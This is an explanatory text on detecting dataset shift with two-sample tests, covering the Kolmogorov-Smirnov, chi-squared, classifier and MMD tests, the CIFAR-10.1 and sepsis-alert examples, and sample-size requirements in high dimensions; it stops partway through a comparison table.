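# Detecting dataset shift with two-sample statistical tests

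## What dataset shift is and how a two-sample test detects it

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train and validate a machine learning model and the data the model later runs on. It can occur when a hospital adopts a risk score that a company developed on patients elsewhere, or when a camera system developed in summer keeps running through winter. A two-sample test detects such a difference by comparing a reference sample, drawn from the distribution P of the training or validation data, with a deployment sample, drawn from the distribution Q of the data in use. It checks whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

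The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program from Epic Systems, scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts across four health systems. The proportion of patients with alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues think this can explain the higher proportion, and it does not involve a software fault.

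Conventional software often gives a warning when an input is wrong, such as text in place of a number. A neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) call this silent failure in *Failing Loudly*. Simple range checks do not help much, because a temperature of 38.5 °C is valid whether 5% or 30% of patients have it. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that errors in input data can cancel the gains from a better algorithm, and that the data should therefore have their own monitoring.

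The direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with the true labels. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". For example, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, so the label for today's prediction may be two weeks away. People test the inputs because they are available immediately. The result is less useful, however, because a detected shift does not indicate how it affects the model (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*).

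### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs, p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, p(y) is the frequency of each label, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. A shift's usual name depends on which of these factors changes.

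In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a data-checking software library, gives the example of a vehicle detector that is trained mostly on images of clear days and then used in heavy fog. A truck in fog is still a truck, but foggy images were rare in training.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Flu season is the standard example. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever, whatever the month. When flu goes from 5% to 20% of patients, the share with a fever rises from 13.5% to 24%, and the probability that a feverish patient has flu rises from about 30% to 67%. Both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed, although flu produces the same symptoms as before. A model that still used the old probabilities would miss cases. It can be corrected by estimating the new label frequencies,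 which doesn't require labels for the new patients.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) itself, in what a given input means. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders for lactate tests, since doctors tend to order one when they suspect sepsis. If the hospital then adopts a policy of ordering the test more often, the same entry in the record becomes much weaker evidence of the disease. (In this example p(x) changes too, because there are more orders. DataEval notes that real events often mix all three kinds.)

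A test on unlabelled inputs can only detect changes in p(x). Covariate shift and label shift both usually change p(x), so an alarm does not show which one occurred. Dolin and colleagues define concept drift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. In that case, a test on the inputs is no more likely to raise an alarm than when there is no shift, however inaccurate the model has become.

### From a difference to a decision

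Two samples from the same distribution usually differ by chance, so a test needs a rule for how much difference to tolerate. The null hypothesis is that P equals Q, and the alternative is that they differ. A test statistic condenses the two samples into one number that grows with the difference between them. The p-value is the probability that this number would be at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives this definition and warns against the common reading of a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value can't be that probability because it is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true.

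Before looking at the data, the analyst fixes a significance level alpha, often 0.05, and then rejects the null hypothesis, which raises an alarm, if the p-value is no larger than alpha. When there is no shift, the probability of an alarm, called the false-alarm rate or type I error rate, is at most alpha. Power is the probability of an alarm when a given shift is present, and it depends on the size and form of the shift, the number of samples and the choice of test. The limit on false alarms applies to one planned test. A team that tests a fresh batch every day at 0.05 should expect a false alarm about every twenty days, so continuous monitoring needs tests built for it.

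For a single numeric feature the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of the reference sample at or below the value x, and G(x) the same share for the deployment sample. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

In an invented example, four earlier patients had lactate readings of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, and four new patients have readings of 2.1, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.3. At x = 1.9, F has reached 1 and G is still 0, so D = 1, the largest value possible. If the null hypothesis holds, the old and new labels are interchangeable, so all 70 ways of splitting the eight readings into two groups of four are equally likely. Only two of them give D = 1, the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and the test rejects at 0.05. If the lowest new reading had been 1.7 instead of 2.1,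 D would have been 0.75. Sixteen of the 70 splits give a D at least that large, so the p-value would have been 0.23.

This is a permutation test. With larger samples there are too many arrangements to list, so the analyst pools the two samples, then shuffles the pool at random, splits it into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, say 999 times. If b of the shuffled values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/1000. The procedure works for any statistic, even one whose distribution under the null hypothesis has no known formula, but it requires the data points to be exchangeable. Successive video frames are not exchangeable because neighbouring frames resemble each other, and shuffling them makes ordinary variation look like a shift.

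The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also has a large-sample formula that makes shuffling unnecessary. With n reference and m deployment points, the test rejects at level 0.05 when D exceeds roughly 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). This threshold is 0.19 for 100 points on each side, 0.061 for 1,000 and 0.0061 for 100,000. The test is most sensitive to changes in the bulk of the distribution. For changes in rare extreme values, DataEval recommends the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails.

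### Categories, and many features at once

Categories have no order, so there is no curve to draw, and Pearson's chi-squared test compares counts instead. In the sepsis example, the two categories are "alert" and "no alert". The expected count in each cell, shown in brackets, is the row total times the column total divided by the grand total. This is the count the cell would hold on average if both rows had the same alert rate.

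| Relative to first COVID-19 case | Alert | No alert | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 953 (1,401) | 9,206 (8,758) | 10,159 |
| Three weeks after | 1,363 (915) | 5,271 (5,719) | 6,634 |

The statistic is the sum over all cells of (observed − expected)²/expected. Under the null hypothesis, for two samples and C categories, it follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. With two categories, the 5% threshold is 3.84. The alert counts give about 421. Two ordinary weeks before the pandemic reached these hospitals had 983 alerts among 10,245 patients and 953 among 10,159. The same calculation on those weeks gives 0.27, with a p-value of 0.60. The 421 somewhat overstates the evidence, because the formula treats patients as independent draws, and patients in the same hospital are not independent.

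Most models have more than one input feature, and testing each one at 0.05 raises the overall false-alarm rate above 0.05. With 32 independent features and no shift, the chance that at least one test rejects is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests, K, and reports a shift only if the smallest p-value falls below alpha/K, which is about 0.0016 for 32 features at an alpha of 0.05. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 32 × 0.05/32 = 0.05 even when the features depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because they could not assume anything about the dependence among their features.

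The correction reduces power, because a shift in one feature must now clear a much stricter threshold. More fundamentally, separate tests cannot detect a change only in the relation between features. For example, if the noise in two sensors was independent and becomes correlated, the distribution of each sensor's readings can stay the same. Testing all features jointly can detect such a change, but it requires a statistic other than D.

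### Testing a batch and flagging an input

A two-sample test produces one result for the whole batch. Detecting a single unusual input is a different task, called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection, and its methods score each input separately. Rabanser and colleagues state that their shift detectors cannot determine whether a given sample is out of distribution.

A two-sample test and a check for unusual individual records can disagree in either direction. An 82-year-old patient is not unusual in a hospital, but if the median age of a thousand patients has risen from 60 to 75, the population has changed, even though a check of individual records may flag none of them. Conversely, a single corrupted record among 1,000 can raise or lower the curve G by at most 0.001, far less than the gap of 0.061 that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test requires at that sample size. That record may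 still lead to a dangerous prediction for one patient, which is a reason to run both kinds of check.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested two kinds of detection method on aerial photographs, those that score single images and those that compare windows of several images. They trained classifiers on one collection of images and applied them to two others, using only classes that the collections shared. On the harder of the two, one network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The single-image methods separated old images from new only moderately. At the threshold that catches 95% of the new images, they would also flag 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. The window methods, tested with 16, 32 or 64 images, generally detected the shift more often as the window grew. One was already reliable at 16 images,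 while another did poorly on small windows. The reported detection rates cover only shifted windows, so they measure power but not the false alarm rate. Larger windows also take longer to fill, which may be too slow for a drone in flight.

### Reading the result

If a test does not reject, the data are compatible with no shift, but usually with many shifts as well. With 100 points on each side, a gap of 0.15 between the two curves is a substantial change in a feature, yet rejection requires an observed D of 0.19. Dolin and colleagues call this outcome "accept", which is an unfortunate word because it suggests that there is no shift. Greenland and colleagues list that inference among the standard misreadings of a p-value. Subasri and colleagues, who studied records from seven Toronto hospitals, found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, but a 14-day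 window moving through the same records showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

A tiny p-value is also easy to over-interpret, because it depends on the sample size as well as the size of the shift. With 100,000 points per side, a gap of less than one percentage point is enough to reject the hypothesis of no shift. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that was supposedly split at random into training and test images. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is hard to see by eye, and their check of the classifier's accuracy indicated that it was harmless.

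One of the detectors in DataEval deals with this by calculating as if a batch never held more than 75 samples, so that only a change of about 0.2 standard deviations or more in the average score sets it off. Reporting the size of the difference next to the p-value seems better, since it discards no data. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read statistics, found fewer mistakes when results were presented as estimates with confidence intervals. For the sepsis alerts, a hospital can do more with an estimated rise of about 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 12, under the same assumption of independent patients) than with a chi-squared value of 421.

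Ten worked cases cover the remaining questions. The first cases cover how to compare whole images, how many samples a test needs, and whether to test raw inputs or a shorter summary of them. The next ones cover what difference label shift makes, whether a detected shift means the model is less accurate, and whether a test can ignore harmless shifts. The later cases cover data streams that someone inspects every day, language models that a provider may change without notice, and how to respond to an alarm by finding the features responsible and reweighting old data to fit the new population.

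## CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1: kernel and classifier tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number per data point, but a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 such photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and ships. Since 2009, researchers have trained image classifiers on 50,000 of them and measured accuracy on the other 10,000, the test set. They also used the test set for years to decide which models to keep, so a high score might have meant only that a model suited those pictures.

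In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a second test set, CIFAR-10.1, by the same procedure as the first. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a library of 80 million images collected by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. They identified the 25 most common nouns in each CIFAR-10 class and looked for unused images under the same nouns, in the same proportions. One author picked about 9,000 candidates by following the original labelling instructions, and a second removed the unclear ones. The team also removed near-duplicates and ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

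*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) reports that every model did worse on the new pictures, with losses of 3 to 15 percentage points. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and VGG, a common type of network, fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. VGG's drop is nearly ten standard errors, so chance does not explain it. The newest models lost the least, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If the models had adapted to the old test pictures, the newest ones should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures probably come from a slightly different and harder distribution.

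Their direct evidence for such a shift was weak. In the 2018 study they added 1,010 of the new pictures to the training set, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011. Accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% in two runs, against 84.9% without the extra pictures, and they took this as evidence that there was no large shift. But the new pictures made up only 2% of the enlarged training set, so the small gain is weak evidence against a large shift. They also trained a classifier to tell old test pictures from new ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, note that this test did not reject the hypothesis of no shift. Using more powerful tests on the same two sets, Liu, Xu and colleagues rejected it.

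The drop in accuracy is evidence that the joint distribution of images and labels changed, provided the models had not adapted to the old test set. The tests below use no class labels, so they compare only the distributions of images.

### Classifier two-sample tests

To run a classifier two-sample test, the analyst marks every reference picture 0 and every deployment picture 1, regardless of what it shows. The analyst then splits the pictures at random into a training part and a held-out part, and trains a classifier on the training part to predict the mark. The test statistic is the classifier's accuracy on the held-out part. If P equals Q, the marks are unrelated to the pictures, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

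Suppose the held-out part has 400 pictures, half from each sample, and the classifier gets 220 of them right, or 55%. Guessing would get 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10, so 220 is two standard deviations above chance. The probability of guessing at least 220 correctly is about 0.026, so the test rejects at the 0.05 level. With only 40 held-out pictures, 55% would be 22 correct answers, and guessing does at least that well 32% of the time.

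The test measures accuracy on held-out pictures because a large network can memorise its training pictures and reach 100% accuracy on them even when P equals Q. Counting correct answers ignores the classifier's confidence, which adds noise, since a picture it assigns to the new set with 51% probability counts as much as one it assigns with 99%. A variant of the test therefore compares the classifier's average score in the two held-out samples.

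### Maximum mean discrepancy

A classifier test compares the samples through one function, the trained classifier. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference in means over a whole class of functions F:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of |E f(X) − E f(Y)|

Here X comes from P, Y comes from Q, and E is the average over the distribution. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D has the same form. It is the largest difference in means over the class of functions that equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it.

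For the MMD, a kernel k determines the class F. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the lengthscale σ. With this kernel, F consists of smooth functions built by adding and subtracting Gaussian bumps, and each function's overall size is limited (formally, its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space is at most 1). The limit is needed because multiplying f by 1,000 would also multiply the difference by 1,000.

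There is no need to search through F, because the best function has a simple form. Its value at a point is proportional to the point's average similarity to data from P minus its average similarity to data from Q. Statisticians call it the witness function, and it is high where reference data are more common and low where deployment data are. Inserting it into the definition gives a formula that contains only average similarities:

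MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q. If P equals Q, the three averages are the same and the expression is zero. A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when P equals Q, as with the Gaussian kernel. The kernel k(x, y) = xy is not characteristic, because it reduces the formula to the squared difference between the two means, which is zero for distributions with equal means even if their spreads differ.

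From n reference points and m deployment points, the unbiased estimate of MMD² is

1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j because a point's similarity to itself is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel, and including it would inflate the average similarity within each sample. "Unbiased" means the estimate is right on average over many samples. When P equals Q, the true value is zero, so some estimates must be negative.

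Take a reference sample {0, 1}, a deployment sample {2, 3} and the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2). Four points can form two pairs in three ways:

| Grouping | Similarity within each pair | Average similarity between pairs | Estimated MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (actual) | 0.6065 and 0.6065 | 0.2221 | 0.769 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.0111 and 0.6065 | 0.3709 | −0.124 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.1353 and 0.1353 | 0.4577 | −0.645 |

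Swapping the two samples does not change the statistic, so each grouping accounts for two of the six possible splits. Only the actual grouping gives a value as high as 0.769, so the p-value is 2/6, or 1/3. This is the smallest p-value possible with two points per sample, so the test cannot reach 0.05 even though these samples do not overlap. With three points per sample the minimum is 0.1, so the test needs at least four per sample. For real datasets, the analyst computes all the similarities once and then shuffles only which points belong to which sample.

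The classifier test is nearly a special case of this. Its kernel is 1/4 if the classifier assigns both pictures to the reference set, and 0 otherwise. If the classifier assigns a share a of the reference pictures and a share b of the deployment pictures to the reference set, the three averages are a²/4, b²/4 and ab/4, so the MMD is |a − b|/2. The accuracy is ½ + (a − b)/2, so the MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and ½, which is 0.05 in the example with 220 correct answers. The variant with average scores corresponds to the kernel f(x)f(y), where f is the classifier's score. Liu and colleagues proved both results. They call the classifier test "almost" a special case because the usual training makes a classifier good at classifying, which is not quite the same as making the test powerful.

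### Learning a kernel

With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is above zero for any shift, but it can be far too small to detect in the available samples. In the four-point example, a lengthscale of 0.1 would make all the similarities practically zero, so all three groupings would give the same result. With a very large lengthscale, all similarities are close to 1 and MMD² is approximately the squared difference in means divided by σ², so the test detects little except a change in the mean.

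Researchers often set the lengthscale to the median distance between data points. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) includes this default in experiments on Blob, an artificial dataset often used to compare such tests. Blob has nine clusters on a 3 × 3 grid. The clusters are round in P, but in Q eight of them are ellipses tilted in various directions. With 270 points per sample, the default detected the difference in 7.0% of runs, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no difference. Most pairs of points lie in different clusters, so the median distance reflects the grid spacing and is much larger than the clusters. Choosing the lengthscale using 270 extra points per sample raised the detection rate to 84.5%.

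To choose well, one needs to know how the kernel affects power. When there is a shift, the estimate of MMD² varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about s/√n, where n is the number of points in each sample and s depends on the kernel and the two distributions. For large n,

power ≈ Φ(√n × MMD²/s − r/(√n × s))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and r/n is the rejection threshold. Because r settles to a constant, the second term shrinks as n grows, and the first decides the outcome. The best kernel is therefore roughly the one with the highest ratio J = MMD²/s. In the first term, doubling J is worth as much as having four times the data. Maximising MMD² alone would not work, since multiplying the kernel by 10 makes MMD² ten times larger but does the same to every shuffled value, and the test's decision stays the same.

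A Gaussian kernel with the best lengthscale still treats all regions of the data alike. On Blob, where each cluster tilts in its own way, no single lengthscale suits them all. On photographs it measures distance pixel by pixel, so a small movement of the object can make two similar pictures look far apart. Liu and colleagues instead learned a deep kernel, which contains a neural network φ:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

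The network turns each image into a short list of features. κ is a Gaussian kernel on these features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The term with ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network learns poor features, and q prevents the kernel from treating images that are very far apart in pixel space as similar. Training adjusts the network, ε and both lengthscales together to increase an estimate of J.

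The training and the test need separate data. A network with hundreds of thousands of parameters can find differences between any two finite samples, including two from the same distribution. If the analyst then ran the permutation test on the same pictures, the actual grouping would give a larger test statistic than the shuffled ones merely because the kernel had been trained on it, and false alarms would be common. Training a new kernel for every shuffle would solve the problem but require hundreds of training runs. Liu and colleagues instead train the kernel on one part of the data and test on the other.

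Splitting the data leaves fewer points for the test itself, which lowers power. Classifier tests lose power in the same way, and they also make less use of the test part because the function they apply to it is already fixed. With a deep kernel, only the features are fixed, and the witness function still depends on the similarities in the test part. The split has to balance training data against test data. Liu and colleagues derived a bound suggesting that, for large samples, the share of data used for training should fall as the total grows.

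### The results on CIFAR-10.1

In each of ten repetitions, Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from each set, then tested on the remaining CIFAR-10.1 images and an equal number from CIFAR-10, at a significance level of 0.05. They report 1,031 remaining images, which implies that CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,031. But Recht and colleagues split it into halves of 1,010 and 1,011 for retraining, a total of 2,021, so 1,031 is probably an error for 1,021. A difference of ten images would hardly affect the results.

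| Test | What it compares in the two samples | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with a deep kernel | Average similarities under the learned kernel | 0.744 |
| Mean-embedding test | Average similarity to a few learned points | 0.588 |
| Classifier test with scores | Average classifier score | 0.529 |
| Classifier test with accuracy | Share of correct answers | 0.452 |
| MMD with an optimised Gaussian kernel | Average similarities between raw pictures | 0.316 |
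| Smooth characteristic functions | Components at a few learned frequencies | 0.171 |

All six rejection rates are well above 0.05, so the images in the two sets do differ statistically. A classifier test based on accuracy missed the difference in 55% of runs, and this low power explains why Recht and colleagues did not get a rejection when they ran a test of this kind. The deep kernel test missed the difference in about a quarter of runs.

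There is only one CIFAR-10.1, so every repetition used the same new pictures. The repetitions differed in how Liu and colleagues divided these and in which old pictures they drew, so the rates don't measure how much the results would vary with another 2,000 new pictures. The rates also don't prove that the detected difference caused the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They also rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a much larger collection, and accuracy on the rebuilt set, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 points lower. But when they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly.

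Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered by changing one component at a time on four other datasets. The accuracy-based classifier test had an average power of 0.553. Switching to the deep kernel but keeping the usual classifier training raised this to 0.597, and training the deep kernel for power raised it to 0.761, so most of the gain came from the training objective. The deep kernel's advantage over an optimised Gaussian kernel depended on the data. With 400 real handwritten digits and 400 generated by a model, the deep kernel detected the difference in 99.6% of runs and the Gaussian kernel in 36.3%. On physics data with only four features per point, the two had almost the same average power, 0.579 and 0.564.

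### Testing without a split

Two tests published in 2023 avoid the split by not learning a kernel. MMDAgg takes a fixed collection of kernels, for example ten Gaussians with different lengthscales, runs an MMD test with each on all the data, and reports a shift if any test rejects. A Bonferroni correction would run each of the ten tests at level alpha/10. MMDAgg instead sets the thresholds by using shuffled data to estimate how often at least one test rejects by chance. Kernels with neighbouring lengthscales tend to reject together, so these thresholds can be less strict than Bonferroni's.

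MMD-FUSE puts the statistics from all the kernels on a common scale and combines them with a soft maximum, a smooth function that gives most weight to the largest values. It then runs one permutation test on the combined statistic. Neither method's kernels depend on which sample each point came from, so permutation tests on the full data remain valid.

English and colleagues measured the benefit of this on Blob. With 270 points per sample, a Gaussian kernel chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other detected the difference in 39.4% of runs. With the same data, MMDAgg detected it in 76.7% of runs and MMD-FUSE in 76.3%. Their own test, which also learns nothing from the data, reached 93.4%. It moves the points of each sample slightly towards those of the other, adds noise, and checks whether the two resulting point clouds match, as they must if P equals Q. Their experiments covered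 only Blob and handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, so they do not show how well the test would work on photographs.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, combined a fixed collection of 20 kernels on Blob and found that some random subsets of five had more power than the full set. Kernels that respond to the same feature of the data add little to each other. In one comparison, a good kernel gained more from a weaker partner with a less correlated statistic than from a stronger partner that largely duplicated it. A partner with almost no power of its own did not help, however different it was. Zhou and colleagues therefore went back to splitting the data, using the training part to learn several kernels that are both powerful and different from one another. On ImageNet against ImageNetV2, they report higher power than MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and the deep kernel.

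*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on CIFAR-10.1. Its test pairs each old picture X with a new picture Y and blends the two. A neural network receives only the blend and predicts the difference Y − X. With an even blend, if P equals Q, either picture is equally likely to be X or Y, so the average difference for any given blend is zero. If the network's predictions agree with the true differences on held-out pairs more than chance allows, the test rejects the hypothesis that P equals Q. Swapping X and Y reverses the sign of a pair's agreement score, so the analyst can find the threshold by randomly flipping the signs of the scores, without running the network again.

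The two versions of the zero-flow test had a power of 99.8% and 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1, with the images enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels. MMD-FUSE reached 94.0%, MMDAgg 86.0%, the deep kernel 83.3%, and the classifier tests 43.3% with scores and 40.1% with accuracy. The difference between MMDAgg and the deep kernel is within the error, since both have standard errors of about 3.5 percentage points. The zero-flow test also splits its data, so avoiding a split is evidently not necessary for high power. What a test learns from the training part can help more than having fewer data points for testing hurts. However, Wang and colleagues list the split as a limitation because it uses the data less efficiently.

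They also compared real CIFAR-10 images with artificial ones from four generative models, using 1,000 of each. On images from rectified flow, the accuracy-based classifier test rejected in 5.7% of runs, about as often as it would if all the images were real. The version of the zero-flow test trained for power rejected in 40.3%. This version had the highest power for three of the four models, while MMD-FUSE did better on the fourth, with 79.0% against 59.6%. On the three models where the zero-flow test did best, its power was only between 32% and 40%, so it failed to detect the difference in most runs.

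## Gaussian simulations: how many samples a test needs

With real photographs, nobody knows how far apart P and Q are, so when a test misses a shift, it is hard to tell whether the shift or the sample was too small. In a simulation, the analyst chooses both distributions and draws many pairs of samples. The share of pairs on which the test rejects is its power against that shift. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, used simulations to check the common belief that kernel tests keep their power when the data have many dimensions.

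In their basic experiment, Reddi and colleagues used two Gaussian distributions, P and Q, with independent coordinates of variance 1. P is centred at the origin and Q at (1, 0, …, 0), so they differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, by one standard deviation. They ran the MMD test with a Gaussian kernel and increased the number of dimensions, d. Power fell at every lengthscale they tried, including the median distance between points, which gave the best results. Power also fell when the means were equal and one coordinate had a variance of 4 in P and 1 in Q. In a third experiment, with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, lengthscales far above the median worked better, but power still fell as d increased.

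### Fair alternatives

Earlier simulations of the MMD test had given conflicting results. Power hardly changed with dimension in one 2012 article but dropped quickly in another from the same year. Reddi and colleagues traced the difference to the choice of Q. The first article used a Q centred at (1, 1, …, 1), which shifted the mean of every coordinate, while the second shifted the mean of only one. Neither article explained its choice.

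To compare such choices, one needs a measure of how different P and Q are that does not depend on any particular test. Reddi and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P, Q) = E log(p(X)/q(X))

Here X comes from P, and p and q are the densities of the two distributions. The divergence is the average evidence that one data point from P provides for P over Q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. For Gaussians with variance 1 in every coordinate, it is ‖δ‖²/2, where δ is the difference between the means and ‖δ‖ is its length. If the mean shifts by 1 in only one coordinate, the divergence is 0.5 for any dimension d. If it shifts by 1 in every coordinate, the divergence is d/2, or 50 at d = 100. Each new dimension then adds as much evidence as the first, so the problem gets easier as d grows. A test can therefore appear unaffected by dimension while using the evidence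 less and less efficiently.

Reddi and colleagues call a series of alternatives fair if the divergence stays constant as d grows. Real shifts need not follow this rule, which is meant for designing simulations. Drift in a camera's exposure changes nearly every pixel, which resembles the (1, 1, …, 1) case, whereas one faulty sensor among a thousand resembles the experiment with a single shifted coordinate.

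### Why an accurate estimate can still miss a shift

The belief in kernel tests also had a theoretical source. The error in estimating MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/√n or faster, and the bound on it is the same in every dimension. But the quantity itself gets smaller. With a lengthscale of √d, which is proportional to the median distance between points, Reddi and colleagues' formula for the Gaussian experiment is

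MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖²/(e(d + 2))

where e is 2.718. For a shift of length 1 this is 0.0036 at d = 100 and 0.000037 at d = 10,000. A procedure that ignored the data and always returned zero would be off by only 0.000037 in the second case, and it would never detect anything.

Estimating δ is harder than testing whether it is zero, but estimation is the more familiar problem and may have misled people about testing. Estimating δ from n points per sample means estimating d numbers, with an expected squared error of 2d/n. At d = 10,000, reducing that error to 1 takes 20,000 points per sample, but a test needs only about 700 to detect that δ is not zero.

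The test's power depends on how large MMD² is relative to the random variation in its estimate, and both decline with d. MMD² declines as 1/d, while the random variation declines more slowly, roughly as 1/√d. Their ratio therefore falls as 1/√d, and n has to grow as √d to compensate.

### The sample size for a shift in the mean

The calculation is simplest for a test on the squared distance between the two sample means. Suppose each sample has n points and every coordinate has variance 1. Each coordinate of the difference X̄ − Ȳ then has variance 2/n. Without a shift, the squared length of this difference is on average 2d/n, with a standard deviation of √(8d)/n. Subtracting the average gives the test statistic

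T = ‖X̄ − Ȳ‖² − 2d/n

Its mean is 0 if there is no shift and ‖δ‖² if there is one. When d is large, T is approximately normal, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects if T is more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For a power of 80%, the mean of T must be another 0.842 standard deviations above this threshold:

‖δ‖² = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(8d)/n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7√d/‖δ‖²

To detect a shift of length 1, the test needs about 70 points per sample at d = 100 and about 700 at d = 10,000. Detecting a shift half as long takes four times as many points.

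This is a first-order approximation because it uses the same standard deviation with and without a shift. A shift increases the variance of T from 8d/n² to 8d/n² + 8‖δ‖²/n. Including the extra term raises the two results to about 79 and 712. The approximation fails when d is small. At d = 1 it gives 7 points, which is fewer than the best possible test needs.

An analyst who knows the direction of the shift can run that best test by projecting all points onto this direction and comparing the two samples' averages. The difference between the averages has variance 2/n, so the requirement becomes ‖δ‖ = 2.487 × √(2/n), or n ≈ 12.4/‖δ‖², in any dimension. At d = 10,000, an analyst who doesn't know the direction needs almost 60 times as many samples.

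The same sample sizes apply to the MMD. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian-kernel MMD test has the same power to detect shifts in the mean of high-dimensional data as a test designed only for means. The proof requires a lengthscale well above the median distance, though their simulations suggest that the median works as well. In high dimensions all pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart, and over that narrow range the kernel is almost linear in squared distance. The MMD therefore depends almost entirely on the squared distance between the means. An analyst who expects a shift in the mean loses almost no power by using the more general MMD test.

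### What no test can guarantee

For Gaussian data with equal variance in all coordinates and a shift of known length, no test can avoid the √d and guarantee 80% power in every direction with substantially fewer points than the squared-distance test. Ramdas and colleagues showed this with a minimax bound, which limits the power any test can guarantee across all directions of shift. The squared-distance test's power matches this bound, including the constants.

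A test can still do better in some directions if it does worse in others. One option is to test each coordinate separately with a Bonferroni correction. The table compares how many points each sample needs for 80% power against a shift of length 1, assuming the variances are known.

| Test | One coordinate shifts, d = 100 | One coordinate shifts, d = 10,000 | All shift equally, d = 100 | All shift equally, d = 10,000 |
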